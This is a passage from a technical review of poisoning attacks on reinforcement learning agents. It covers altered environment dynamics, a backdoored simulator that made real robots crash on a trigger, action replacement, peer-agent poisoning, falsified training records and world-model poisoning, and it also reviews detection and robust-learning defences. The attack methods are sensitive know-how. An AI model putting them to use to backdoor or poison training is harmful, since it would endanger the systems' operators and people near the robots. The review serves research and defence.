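The fraction in the first term is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, which makes the term zero. The second term measures how far the parameters $e_i$ have moved from their natural values $e_0$, as a share of the largest permitted change. It is needed because the embedding reflects only the parts of the environment that the victim has visited. The weight $\omega$ sets the balance between the two terms.

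Neither term is a reliable substitute for what it replaces. Similar embeddings do not guarantee similar behaviour, because the encoder may place importantly different behaviours close together. Distance between parameters can also be a poor guide to distance between dynamics. On the grid, the dynamics depend only on the relative heights of neighbouring cells, so raising every cell by the same amount would increase the parameter distance without changing the dynamics.

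### How large the changes were

On a grid with elevations, the attacker wanted the victim to travel along the border instead of taking the best path. The double-black-box attack did about as well against a Q-learning victim as the 2021 attack, which used a full model. In a transfer test, Q-learning and Sarsa victims adopted the target route within 500 episodes, and a Monte Carlo victim had reached 80 percent by then.

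Xu and colleagues also measured how far the elevations had moved when the success rate reached 100 percent:

| Weight $\omega$ on environment changes | Distance from natural elevations | Second figure reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.55 | 0.538 |
| 0.1 | 17.88 | 0.447 |
| 0.2 | 17.61 | 0.440 |
| 0.3 | 16.49 | 0.412 |
| 0.4 | 16.43 | 0.411 |
| 0.5 | 16.11 | 0.402 |

They describe the second figure as the percentage of parameters that the attacker altered. But in every row it equals the distance divided by 40, as one would expect if it were the distance as a share of the largest permitted change. If so, even the smallest attack changed the terrain by 40 percent of the permitted maximum.

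Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 produced two thirds of the reduction. Raising it further added little and made the strategy harder to learn. Training took 300 episodes at a weight of 0.1 and 800 at 0.5. The double-black-box attacker took about 23 hours to train on a workstation graphics card, and the attacker with a full model took 19. By contrast, Rakhsha and colleagues computed an attack on every row of a 100-state chain in about two minutes. Once trained, either attacker could deploy its strategy in about 30 seconds.

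### Wind and a lunar lander

The 2022 paper also attacks learners in LunarLander, a simulated task in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The states are continuous, so the attacker has no table of transitions to edit. Instead, the attacker controls the strength and direction of the wind, aiming to make the craft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps rather than land.

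The attacker could change the wind every 80 episodes. The victims used the deep reinforcement learning algorithms DQN, PPO and VPG. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, while PPO and VPG adjust the policy directly. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the victim's embedding was more than 90 percent similar to the desired one.

| Victim | Attacker practised on | Epochs until success |
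|---|---|---|
| DQN | DQN | 2 |
| DQN | PPO | 2 |
| PPO | PPO | 3 |
| PPO | DQN | 3 |
| VPG | DQN or PPO | 10 |

The choice of proxy did not affect the number of epochs in this test. VPG was slower with either proxy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its less frequent updates.

These results are the best evidence that attacks through physical settings can affect learners with neural networks. But success is measured as a similarity computed with the attacker's own encoder, and the attacker trains its strategy to increase that similarity. Plots of the embeddings show the victims' trajectories overlapping with the desired ones, but they depend on the same encoder. A count of how often the victims hovered for 1,000 steps in normal wind would have been a more direct measure.

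The DQN victim's similarity also dropped towards the end of the first epoch, before the attacker changed the wind again. Xu takes this as a sign that the attacker needs to keep adapting. The drop also suggests that the first wind setting did not make hovering the best policy. If it had, a good learner would have had no reason to abandon hovering.

### What the attacker still needs

Xu and colleagues say the double-black-box attack assumes only the ability to alter the environment's parameters, but their procedure requires much more, as the table shows.

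| Requirement | Fixed poisoned model | 2021 attack on an unknown learner | Double-black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural transition probabilities | yes | yes | no |
| Effect of parameters on transitions | does not apply | yes | no |
| Victim's algorithm | no | no | no |
| Observation of the victim | every state and action | sample trajectories | sample trajectories |
| Control during training | outcomes of non-target actions | parameters, at intervals | parameters, at intervals |
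| Practice runs with a proxy | no | yes | yes |
| Description of the target | an action for every state | actions for chosen states | example trajectories |

The practice runs may be the hardest requirement to meet outside a simulator. The attacker has no formula for the environment but must be able to run hundreds of complete training sessions in it, with the same task and rewards. This is feasible for LunarLander, which anyone can download, but a firm's warehouse is much harder to copy. The example trajectories also take work. For the lander, Xu and colleagues first had to train an agent to hover by giving it different rewards.

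According to the thesis, an attack strategy works on different learners but only for the task on which the attacker practised. A new start or destination on the same grid would require a new strategy. Learning a strategy also becomes harder as the number of states grows, because the attacker has more parameters to try and the target states are more thinly spread.

### No feasibility test and no cost bound

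Rakhsha and colleagues can sometimes prove that an attack exists, or that a particular kind of attack does not, but there is no such test for the learned attacks. If the attacker fails after 800 practice episodes, the target policy may be impossible to install with the available parameters, or the attacker may not have trained well enough. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the environment is safe.

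Each successful run also shows that a change of a certain size is enough, but there is no known lower bound on the change a better attacker would need. By contrast, for attacks that change rewards, the 2020 paper used as the baseline gives one limit on the change per step below which no attack can succeed, and another above which an attack exists.

A victim that learns well is also less certain to adopt the target policy. The mismatch bound for online attacks assumes one fixed environment in which the target policy is best. When the parameters keep changing, the bound can apply only after the last change, and only if the target policy is best in the final setting. The attacks by Xu and colleagues include no check for this and stop as soon as the victim shows the target behaviour, even if further training would undo it. An assessor with a model of the environment can compute the best policy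 for the final setting and check whether it takes the target actions.

Both attacks also assume that the victim does not notice the changes and keeps learning as normal. The 2022 paper acknowledges that some algorithms can detect and adapt to shifts in environment parameters, and it leaves tests against them to future work. Slow learners may have a better chance of noticing, because the attacker needs more epochs to steer them. In LunarLander, VPG went through ten epochs and DQN went through two.

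### Later attacks with less access

The same group continued this work in *Poisoning the Well* (Bector, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which studies attacks on a group of learners at the same time, and *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* (Bector, Aradhya and colleagues, 2024), which studies attacks that force a specific behaviour on the victim rather than just disrupting its training. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (2024), the attacker also aims for a complete target policy and does not need to know the victim's algorithm, but does not change the environment's transition probabilities.

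*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the missing theory by narrowing the attack's goal. In its setting, a developer releases a simulator for training robots and wants to plant a backdoor, meaning that the trained agent behaves normally until it sees a certain signal and then takes a particular action. Many simulators receive actions and return states, while the user's own code computes the rewards, so the developer can neither see nor change the rewards.

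During training, the simulator occasionally shows the agent this signal. If the agent responds with the desired action, training continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. The simulated physics stays the same.

Rathbun and colleagues do not need to know the rewards, because acting at random is a poor strategy in almost any task worth training for. Assuming that an optimal policy never acts at random, they prove that every optimal policy in the altered simulator does what the attacker wants when the signal is present and is optimal for the original task when it is absent.

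In three simulated control tasks, the signal was an artificial marker added to the agents' observations. The agents obeyed it 92 to 99 percent of the time, although it had appeared in only 1 percent of training steps. Rathbun and colleagues also trained agents with depth-camera images and transferred them to two real robots. With the signal present, the first robot drove into another robot at a crossing, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying.

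## Changing the apparent dynamics through actions, other agents or training records

The backdoored simulator that Rathbun and colleagues built replaces some of the agent's actions, and the agent learns from the results as if the actions it chose had caused them. An attacker can also make an agent learn false dynamics by controlling another agent in the same environment or by falsifying the records the agent learns from. These methods need less control over the environment than rewriting its transition table, but most of them restrict which false rows of the table the attacker can make the agent learn.

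### Replacing the agent's action

Suppose the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, and the attacker passes action $b$ to the environment with probability $w(b|s,a)$. The agent credits the result to $a$, so it learns from

$$\widehat{P}(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_b w(b|s,a)\,P(s,b,\cdot),\qquad \widehat{R}(s,a)=\sum_b w(b|s,a)\,R(s,b).$$

The false transition row is a weighted average of the real rows for that state. The rewards are averaged with the same weights, so the attacker cannot choose them separately. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that changing the transitions directly is like replacing the agent's action with one that need not exist in the environment, which makes it a strictly stronger attack than replacing the action with a real one.

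In the two-state example, the real actions in High lead back to High with probability 0.9 and 0.5. An attacker who replaces only "stay" can therefore make it appear to lead there with any probability between 0.5 and 0.9, but not with the 0.25 that a margin of 0.1 requires. At best, "stay" behaves exactly like "leave" and the two policies tie. To give "leave" a positive margin, the attacker must also alter rewards or interfere when the agent chooses "leave":

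| Attack | "Stay" appears to lead to High | "Leave" appears to lead to High | Margin for "leave" | Steps altered once the agent always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "stay" with "leave" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| Replace "stay" with "leave" and cut its reward to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | none |
| Replace "stay" with "leave", and "leave" with "stay" 42% of the time | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.1 | 25% |
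| Exchange the two actions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 83% |

The tie does not depend on equal rewards. In the version where "leave" has a reward of only 0.8, replacing "stay" with "leave" also lowers the apparent reward for "stay" to 0.8.

The same reasoning covers any environment. If the attacker never interferes with the target's own actions, the values under the target policy stay the same, and the apparent Q-value of any other action is

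$$\widehat{Q}^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a)=\sum_b w(b|s,a)\,Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,b).$$

An average can't be lower than its smallest term, so the attacker can't make an action look worse than the worst real action in that state. If the target policy's own action is the worst one, no replacement can make it look strictly better than the others. The attack works if High has a third action, such as the earlier "flee", which leads back to High with probability 0.1. Replacing "stay" with "flee" then gives "leave" a margin of 0.143.

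### Installing a policy by action replacement alone

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who can change each of a learner's actions before it reaches the environment, for example by altering a self-driving car's braking signal. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a complete target policy in a task with episodes of $H$ steps. Liu and Lai define the attack's cost as the number of actions the attacker changes and its loss as the number of steps on which the learner departs from the target.

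Liu and Lai's simplest attack swaps the target policy's action with the optimal one in every state. This makes the target policy look optimal, but the attacker must intervene on most steps throughout training. They add that the attack does not reduce the learner's reward, because a learner that chooses the target's action performs the optimal one. That is true only while the attacker is present. In the two-state example, the learner would earn 0.833 per step during training and 0.5 after the attacker left.

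To avoid constant intervention, Liu and Lai leave the target's actions alone and require that, in every state and at every step of the episode,

$$V^{\pi_\dagger}(s)>\min_a Q^{\pi_\dagger}(s,a).$$

In other words, every state must have an action that is worse than the target's. They describe this as a requirement that the target is not the worst policy, but it is stricter, because a single state without a worse action violates it. If each state has only two actions, the other action must already be worse everywhere, so the target policy is already optimal and needs no attack. The chain and navigation environments that Rakhsha and colleagues used have two actions per state, so an attacker limited to replacing non-target actions could not have installed any new policy there.

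Where the condition holds, an attacker who knows the environment can proceed as follows. When the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the worst action with probability $\alpha$ and the target's action otherwise. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference, over all states and steps, between the value of the target's action and that of the worst one. Each departure from the target then costs the learner at least $\alpha\Delta$, so the expected number of departures is at most

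$$\frac{\text{regret}}{\alpha\,\Delta}.$$

The attacker changes no more actions than this, because it intervenes only when the learner departs. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the lowest bound.

An attacker who does not know the environment must find out which action is worst. Liu and Lai's second attack, LCB-H, estimates this from the states, actions and rewards that pass between the learner and the environment. It replaces the learner's action with the one whose value could plausibly be lowest, so it tries uncertain candidates until it has enough data to rule them out.

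LCB-H sets $\alpha=1/H$ because the attacker also needs to see what happens under the target policy. The attacker usually substitutes the target policy's action, and reweights the resulting episodes to correct for the steps on which it did something else. With this $\alpha$, the correction never multiplies an observed reward by more than about 2.72, which keeps the estimates stable. However, each departure from the target policy now reduces the learner's return by only $\Delta/H$, so the learner may take longer to adopt that policy.

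Liu and Lai tested both attacks on a ring of ten states with five actions: stay, or move one or two states in either direction. They chose the target policy at random, except that it never used the worst action. Three learners with known regret bounds each trained for a billion episodes of ten steps. The number of times the learner departed from the target policy and the number of actions the attacker changed both grew only logarithmically with training time. LCB-H did nearly as well as the attack that knew the environment.

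The proof for LCB-H would not have predicted this. Its bound contains the term

$$\frac{307\,|S|\,|A|\,H^4\log(2|S||A|T/p)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps and $p$ sets the permitted chance of failure. Mean rewards in the test ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so $\Delta$ could not exceed 0.6. The term therefore comes to more than 11 billion, but the whole run had only 10 billion steps.

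### Combining replaced actions with false rewards

Rangi and colleagues give their attacker control over both actions and rewards, but every reward the learner sees must lie between 0 and 1. They prove that neither kind of change is always enough if the attacker leaves the target's actions alone. Their counterexample is the two-step environment on which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues later tried their test. It has two states:

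- In the first state, the target's action pays 0.25 and keeps the learner there. The other action pays 1 and leads to the second state.
- In the second state, the target's action pays 0.6 and keeps the learner there.

A learner that starts in the first state and follows the target policy earns 0.5. One that deviates on the first step and then follows the target earns 1.6, with 1 from the first step and 0.6 from the second. An attacker who can falsify only rewards can cut the 1 to 0, but the learner still earns 0.6, which is more than 0.5. An attacker who can change only actions can replace the deviation with the target's action, which lowers the total to 0.5, a tie. The paper's main text describes deviating as strictly better under either attack, but its proof for replaced actions establishes only the tie. The tie is enough for the theorem, because the attacker needs the target to be strictly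 better.

The attack works if, whenever the learner deviates from the target policy, the attacker both replaces the learner's action with the target policy's and reports a reward of 0. In the counterexample, a learner that deviates then earns 0.25, which is 0.25 less than the target policy earns. In the two-state example with High and Low, the same attack gives "leave" a margin of 0.5.

The attack works in general because a deviation leads to the same next states as the target's action but gives no reward. With each deviation, the learner therefore loses at least the smallest average reward of any target action, which Rangi and colleagues assume is above zero. If the learner's regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, the number of replaced actions and the total change to rewards also grow with $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. However, the bound on these quantities can be very large if the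 smallest average reward is close to zero.

This attacker needs to know only the target policy and the lowest permitted reward, not the transition table required for Rakhsha and colleagues' attack. If rewards have no limits, Rangi and colleagues' attacker does not need to change the actions. It estimates the average rewards and imposes a penalty large enough to outweigh anything the learner could gain later in the episode.

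### Controlling another agent

An attacker may be able to change what an agent experiences by behaving differently in the same environment. Earlier research trained opponents to defeat agents that had finished learning. Mohammadi and colleagues instead let the attacker control a peer of the victim during training, to install a target policy. They call this implicit poisoning because the attacker changes neither the environment nor the victim's observations. They penalise the attacker according to how far the peer departs from its usual behaviour.

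Let $\pi_1(s,b)$ be the probability that the peer takes action $b$ in state $s$. When the victim takes action $a$, it experiences the row

$$\widehat{P}(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_b\pi_1(s,b)\,P(s,b,a,\cdot),$$

where $P(s,b,a,\cdot)$ is the real row for the two actions together. The reward is the corresponding average. This is again a mixture, but the peer can contribute outcomes that none of the victim's actions would produce alone. On the other hand, the peer acts without seeing the victim's choice, so the same weights apply to all the victim's actions in that state.

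Suppose a peer in High can either help or block. Helping leaves the transitions unchanged. Blocking lowers the probability that "stay" leads to High from 0.9 to 0.1 but does not affect "leave". If the peer blocks more than half the time, "leave" becomes the better action, and blocking 81 percent of the time gives it a margin of 0.1. If blocking instead reduced both actions' chances of reaching High by the same factor, the attack would fail no matter how often the peer blocked.

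Mohammadi and colleagues use a one-step game to show that the peer may have to behave unpredictably. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer's choice between two options, or $r$ for sitting out, where $r$ is less than 1. If the peer always picks the same option, the victim does better by matching it than by sitting out. Even if the peer picks at random, guessing earns the victim 0.5 on average, so the attacker can make sitting out better by $\epsilon$ only if $r$ is at least $0.5+\epsilon$. An attacker who could change the rewards directly could raise $r$ above 1.

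### How hard it is to find a suitable peer behaviour

The earlier result that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard comes from a proof that encodes logical satisfiability problems as poisoning problems. The difficulty is that the peer's behaviour affects both what the victim receives in each state and how often it visits that state. If the peer cannot influence transitions, the visit frequencies are fixed, and a linear program finds the behaviour that gives the target policy its largest margin. (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* notes that feasibility is also NP-hard for an attacker who flips preference labels.)

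The paper's upper bound on cost covers only this easier case. Let $\bar\chi_\epsilon$ be the amount by which the target policy falls short under the peer's usual behaviour, and $\chi^*$ the amount by which it exceeds the required margin under the peer's best behaviour, both converted to differences in Q-values as before. Blending the two behaviours gives an attack with

$$\mathrm{Cost}\;\le\;2\,|S|^{1/p}\,\max_{s,a}\frac{\bar\chi_\epsilon(s,a)}{\chi^*(s,a)+\bar\chi_\epsilon(s,a)}.$$

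The bound requires transitions that do not depend on the peer, so it applies only to attacks that work through rewards. There is no corresponding upper bound for a peer that poisons the dynamics.

The lower bound does cover such a peer:

$$\mathrm{Cost}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\max\bar\chi_0}{\max|R|+\gamma\max|V|}.$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary discounted sum of rewards, which can reach $\max|R|/(1-\gamma)$. When $V$ equals that maximum and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is only 0.005 times the ratio of the gap to the largest absolute reward. Like the lower bounds for direct attacks, it gives an assessor little reassurance.

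Mohammadi and colleagues contrast these difficulties with direct attacks, which their abstract describes as always feasible. This is true of attacks on unbounded rewards, alone or combined with transitions, but attacks on transitions alone can fail. They correct the claim in a footnote, attributing such failures to the attacker's inability to change transitions arbitrarily. This explanation is incomplete because even complete freedom over the transitions does not help when all rewards are equal.

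### What peers achieved in simulation

For small environments, Mohammadi and colleagues search for a suitable peer policy in small steps. At each step, they hold the victim's visit frequencies fixed, solve a convex problem for a slightly different peer policy, and recalculate the frequencies. In their main tests, no action probability changes by more than 0.01 per step.

One test adapts the nine-state navigation task. The peer normally always goes left, and the attacker wants the victim to go right in every state. The victim earns 5 more when the two agents choose the same direction and 5 less when they differ. In another test, an inventory task, the victim orders stock for a warehouse that holds up to nine items, and the peer controls demand, which is normally random. The attacker wants the victim to restock to seven items each time and order nothing when it has more. This setup resembles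 the example by Rakhsha and colleagues in which a rival places orders.

In both tasks, searching in small steps found attacks that required less effort than those from large steps or a simple fixed strategy. Attacks were harder when the required margin was larger or the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time. In some of these cases the search found no attack, though one may still exist.

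The other two tests use neural networks and continuous positions. The victim's reward depends on how close it is to a goal, and the attacker wants it to stop some distance from that goal. The attacker alternates between training the peer and training a simulated victim, giving the victim five times as many episodes so that it can adapt to each change in the peer. Training one attacker took a little over half an hour.

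The peer can block the victim's way on a line, but the victim could walk around it on a plane, so Mohammadi and colleagues add a penalty for coming too close. When the attack put enough weight on success, it brought newly trained victims closer to the target behaviour than simple strategies did. On the plane, the victims' average distance from the goal was almost what the target policy required.

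The results show that a peer can install a chosen policy, but only the test on the line isolates an attack on transitions, because the reward in that test depends solely on the victim's own position. In the other three tests, the peer's actions also affect the reward directly, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from false dynamics.

### Falsifying the recorded next state

An attacker can also change the agent's training records without changing its environment. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, the attacker intercepts each record of a state, action, reward and next state, and falsifies the last two to install a complete target policy. The attacker knows which next states are possible after each action, but not their probabilities.

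With probability $u$, the attacker replaces the recorded next state with a random choice among the $n$ possible ones. For each of these states, the learner therefore sees

$$\widehat{P}(s,a,s')=(1-u)\,P(s,a,s')+\frac{u}{n}.$$

The attacker can choose a different $u$ for each state and action. This rules out impossible transitions and doesn't require the attacker to know $P$, but leaves only one adjustable number per row.

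In the two-state example, "leave" already produces an even choice between High and Low, so the method can only bring "stay" down to the level of "leave" and cannot change "leave" at all. Any positive margin must come from false rewards, as it must when the attacker replaces "stay" with "leave". Falsified records do not have this limit in general. If the attacker could change High to Low in 65 percent of the "stay" records, "stay" would appear to lead to High with probability 0.25.

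The attacker adjusts the false rewards and the values of $u$ while the learner trains. The attacker tries to keep the squared changes small while making the Q-value of each target action exceed those of the alternatives by a set amount. The attack was tested in a maze where each attempted move leaves the agent in place with probability 0.7. From the starting position, an unattacked Q-learner moves right, but the attacker wants it to move down, through cells that carry a penalty. In five runs, the learner adopted the downward move, and its Q-value exceeded those of the alternatives by the intended margin of 1.

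This success depended heavily on falsifying the rewards. Each move in this maze has two possible results, so falsifying the next state can raise a move's apparent success rate from 0.3 to at most 0.5 but can never lower it. Because the attacker could not make the move to the right look less reliable, it lowered the reward for going right and raised the reward for going down. Going down is the target action, so the attacker has to keep falsifying records after the learner complies.

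The test also made learning easier than usual. At every iteration, the environment supplied one record for each state and action, so the learner never had to explore. In a continuous run, a falsified record might end in Low although the next one began in High. A learner that treats each record separately would not notice the mismatch, but anyone who compared consecutive records could. The paper leaves a proof that the attack converges to future work.

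### Poisoning the data behind a world model

Many planning agents use a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow each action. Developers may train the model on a large dataset and later fine-tune it on records from a particular robot or simulator. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* introduces SWAAP, an attack on the fine-tuning. The attacker can change the next state in up to a tenth of the fine-tuning records, but not the starting states, actions or rewards. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows the world model's weights and training method, and can collect data from the environment.

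SWAAP does not try to install a chosen policy. It only lowers the agent's reward, in two stages:

1. The attacker searches for a harmful world model that leads the planner to act badly but still makes predictions close to the real dynamics.
2. The attacker selects the records that disagree most with the harmful model and changes their next states so that ordinary fine-tuning moves the victim's model towards it. A penalty discourages changes larger than the original model's usual prediction errors.

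The main victim is TD-MPC2, an agent that plans three steps ahead with a world model trained on a million records. Fine-tuning used another 5,000 records, and the attacker could change 500 of them. The table gives average total rewards for six of the twelve tasks. In the last column, the attacker replaces the victim's world model with the harmful one, which an attacker with access only to records could not do.

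| Task | No attack | Random changes to records | SWAAP | Harmful model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Dog running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP lowered the reward in all twelve tasks, by 4 to 25 percent, with settings that favour small, inconspicuous changes. Looser settings did more damage. In the pushing and stacking tasks, random changes were at least as harmful as SWAAP, so searching for a harmful model did not always help. Installing that model directly did far more damage than SWAAP in most tasks. The hard part is therefore getting the victim to learn the harmful model from a few hundred false records.

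A limit on how many records an attacker can falsify also restricts which policies the attacker can install. If the planner in the two-state example estimates transition probabilities by counting records, the attacker must falsify 65 percent of the "stay" records to get a margin of 0.1. An attacker who can falsify 10 percent of all records can do this only if "stay" makes up less than about 15 percent of the data. If the data came from an agent that almost always stayed, the same limit would let the attacker lower the apparent chance of reaching High only from 0.9 to about 0.78. False records therefore have the most effect on actions that are rare in the data.

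SWAAP's main version has the same problem with consecutive records as the maze attack. When a developer stores whole trajectories, each intermediate state appears twice, as the result of one action and as the starting point for the next. A stricter version changes both copies and keeps the altered state consistent with what follows. With 5 percent of the records poisoned, this version lowered the humanoid's walking score to 784.

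In these experiments the attacker edits the world model's compressed internal states rather than raw sensor readings. An initial test suggests that the attacker can also succeed by altering sensor readings, without knowing the victim's exact weights.

Steering such a planner towards a chosen policy remains untested. The paper explains that this could be harder than lowering the planner's reward, because there may be no world model close to the real dynamics that would lead the planner to adopt the bad policy the attacker wants.

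## Detecting altered transitions and training in spite of them

Every attack described so far relies on the victim trusting its model or its experience. A defender can instead check the transitions for tampering, or choose a policy that does well even if some transitions are false. How well either approach works depends mostly on whether the defender has trusted information about the original dynamics. Rakhsha and colleagues leave defences to future work, so most of what follows comes from research on other problems.

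### Testing rows against a trusted model

If the defender has a reference model from before the attack, such as an archived copy of a simulator, each next state the agent reaches is evidence about whether a transition row still matches the reference. The defender can measure this evidence with the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the observed state's probability under the altered row to its probability under the original row. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

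In the two-state example, the non-target-only attack with a margin of 0.1 lowers the chance that "stay" leads to High from 0.9 to 0.25. An arrival in Low is 7.5 times as likely under the altered row, which adds 2.01 nats of evidence for tampering. An arrival in High subtracts 1.28. On average, each try of "stay" yields

$$0.75\times2.01-0.25\times1.28=1.19\text{ nats},$$

which is the KL divergence of the altered row from the original. If the defender starts with even odds, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes $\ln100=4.61$ nats, or about four tries.

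The attack that spreads its changes over both rows in High leaves less evidence per try:

| Altered row | Chance of High, before and after | Evidence per try | Tries for odds of 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay", non-target-only attack | 0.9 to 0.25 | 1.19 nats | 4 |
| "Stay", spread-out attack | 0.9 to 0.636 | 0.25 nats | 19 |
| "Leave", spread-out attack | 0.5 to 0.764 | 0.15 nats | 32 |

These figures assume that the defender knows what the altered row would look like. A defender who knows only the original row can calculate how likely the data would be without an attack. Three or more arrivals in Low out of four tries would happen only 0.4 percent of the time in the original environment, but 74 percent of the time in the poisoned one. Checking many rows requires a stricter threshold, because some rows will look unusual by chance. With 200 rows, as in the 100-state chain, the defender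 needs about seven tries of a row to have the same chance of catching this attack while keeping the risk of any false alarm below 5 percent.

An agent changes its policy as it learns, so its training log is not a standard statistical sample. Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025), in *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, show that a chi-square test, which compares observed frequencies with those a reference predicts, is still valid for these logs if the agent visits every state-action pair often enough. Visits to a pair may become rarer over time, but their number must grow faster than roughly the square root of the log's length. If the agent eventually stops taking an action in some state, no estimate of the transition probabilities for that pair can satisfy a limit theorem of this kind.

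### When the agent stops producing evidence

This condition matters for non-target-only attacks, in which the agent produces evidence only when it departs from the target policy. A learner whose regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$ may depart only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, which is at the edge of what the theorem covers. After adopting "leave", the Q-learner in the earlier example, which explores at a rate of 0.001, tries "stay" about once every 4,000 steps, so collecting four tries would take about 16,000 steps. The spread-out attack is easier to detect at this stage. The learner uses the altered "leave" row constantly, so a defender could reach odds of 100 to 1 in about 46 steps.

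The early part of the log contains much more evidence of tampering. To adopt "leave", the learner must learn that "stay" leads to High less than half the time. Each try of "stay" gives it only 0.13 nats of evidence that the probability is 0.25 rather than 0.5, about a ninth of what the defender gets by comparing 0.25 with 0.9. By the time the learner has enough evidence to prefer "leave", the defender normally has more than enough to detect the attack. A defender should therefore keep the records from early training, or make the finished agent try each action a few times.

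After deployment, the defender can also compare the agent's predicted rewards with those it receives in the real environment, but this may not reveal an attack. For an agent trained under the non-target-only attack, the predicted reward from "leave" is 0.5 per step, which matches what it receives. After the spread-out attack, the prediction would be 0.68 and the actual reward 0.5.

*Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* describes how to recover from an attack at this point. The agent uses knowledge shared among agents to fit a model of its deployment environment's dynamics, then improves its policy on trajectories generated with that model. In a three-dimensional grid world, poisoned policies recovered good performance after two episodes of interaction, even when some of the agents that supplied the shared knowledge were also poisoned. In the two-state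 example, such a method would need at least some records of "stay" in the real environment.

### Imperfect references and no reference

Comparing transitions against a reference only reveals changes larger than the reference's own errors. The SWAAP attack in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* exploits this by keeping false records within the usual prediction error of the victim's original world model. In the paper's tests, SWAAP remained effective against filters that remove records with large prediction errors, a CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations over time, and TRIM, which repeatedly discards the worst-fitting records and retrains. None of these defences was designed to counter SWAAP, so a purpose-built one might do better.

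If the attacker starts partway through training, the defender can compare later data with earlier data. *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) develops a sequential test for a change in dynamics that does not require knowledge of the old or new dynamics. The test examines pairs of consecutive states. For a learning agent, the defender would also have to account for the action between them, since a new policy changes the sequence of states even if the environment stays the same. Such tests suit attacks that alter friction or wind at intervals.

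They cannot help if the attacker uses the same poisoned model from the first step. Consider two possibilities:

- "Stay" really leads to High with probability 0.9, and an attacker lowers this to 0.25 throughout training.
- "Stay" really leads to High with probability 0.25, and there is no attacker.

The learner's experience has the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart using only that experience. A learner that does well in the second case must adopt "leave", so it will also adopt "leave" in the first.

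### What corruption-robust learning guarantees

Researchers in corruption-robust reinforcement learning study how much a learner loses when an adversary interferes with some of its training. Their results are regret bounds, usually for tasks with fixed-length episodes. The bounds grow with the total corruption $C$, which is how far the adversary moves the environment from the original, summed over $T$ episodes.

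*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) gave the first such guarantee to cover corrupted transitions as well as rewards. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) then reduced the effect of corruption, and *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced it further. The table compares the bounds for a million episodes and $C=500$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible regret is 1 per episode.

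| Result | Regret grows like | Regret per episode |
|---|---|---|
| *Corruption-robust exploration* | $(1+C)\sqrt{T}+C^2$ | 0.75 |
| *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms* | $\sqrt{T}+C^2$ | 0.25 |
| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}+C$ | 0.0015 |

Wei and colleagues designed a learner that works without being given $C$. It runs several copies of a robust algorithm, each tuned to a different guess at $C$, and compares their rewards to identify guesses that are too low. Its dependence on $C$ is the best possible because it matches a lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved in 2021.

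This guarantee protects against an attack on a small share of episodes, but not against a permanent one. Wei and colleagues measure the corruption in an episode as the change to the most heavily altered row, whether or not the learner uses it, multiplied by the episode's length. In ten-step episodes of the two-state example, poisoning "stay" adds 6.5 to $C$ per episode, so a $C$ of 500 corresponds to only 77 poisoned episodes out of a million. If the attacker poisons every episode, the bound is 6.5 per episode, which exceeds the largest possible regret.

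The online attacker's cost, by contrast, counts only the altered rows the learner uses, so it falls as the learner complies. If corruption were measured in the same way, by the number of outcomes the attacker actually overrides, no learner could guarantee a regret of $\sqrt{T}+C$. A learner with that guarantee would rarely choose "stay" in the environment where "stay" really leads to High a quarter of the time. It would choose "stay" just as rarely under the attack that imitates this environment, so the attacker would override few outcomes. The guarantee would then imply low regret, but the learner would be losing 0.333 on nearly every step.

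### Regret against the poisoned environment

Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, also prove a bound of the form $\sqrt{T}+C^P$, and it holds even if an adversary sets the rewards arbitrarily. (They work with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Their corruption measure is

$$C^P=\min_{P'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\max_{s,a}\|P_t(s,a,\cdot)-P'(s,a,\cdot)\|_1,$$

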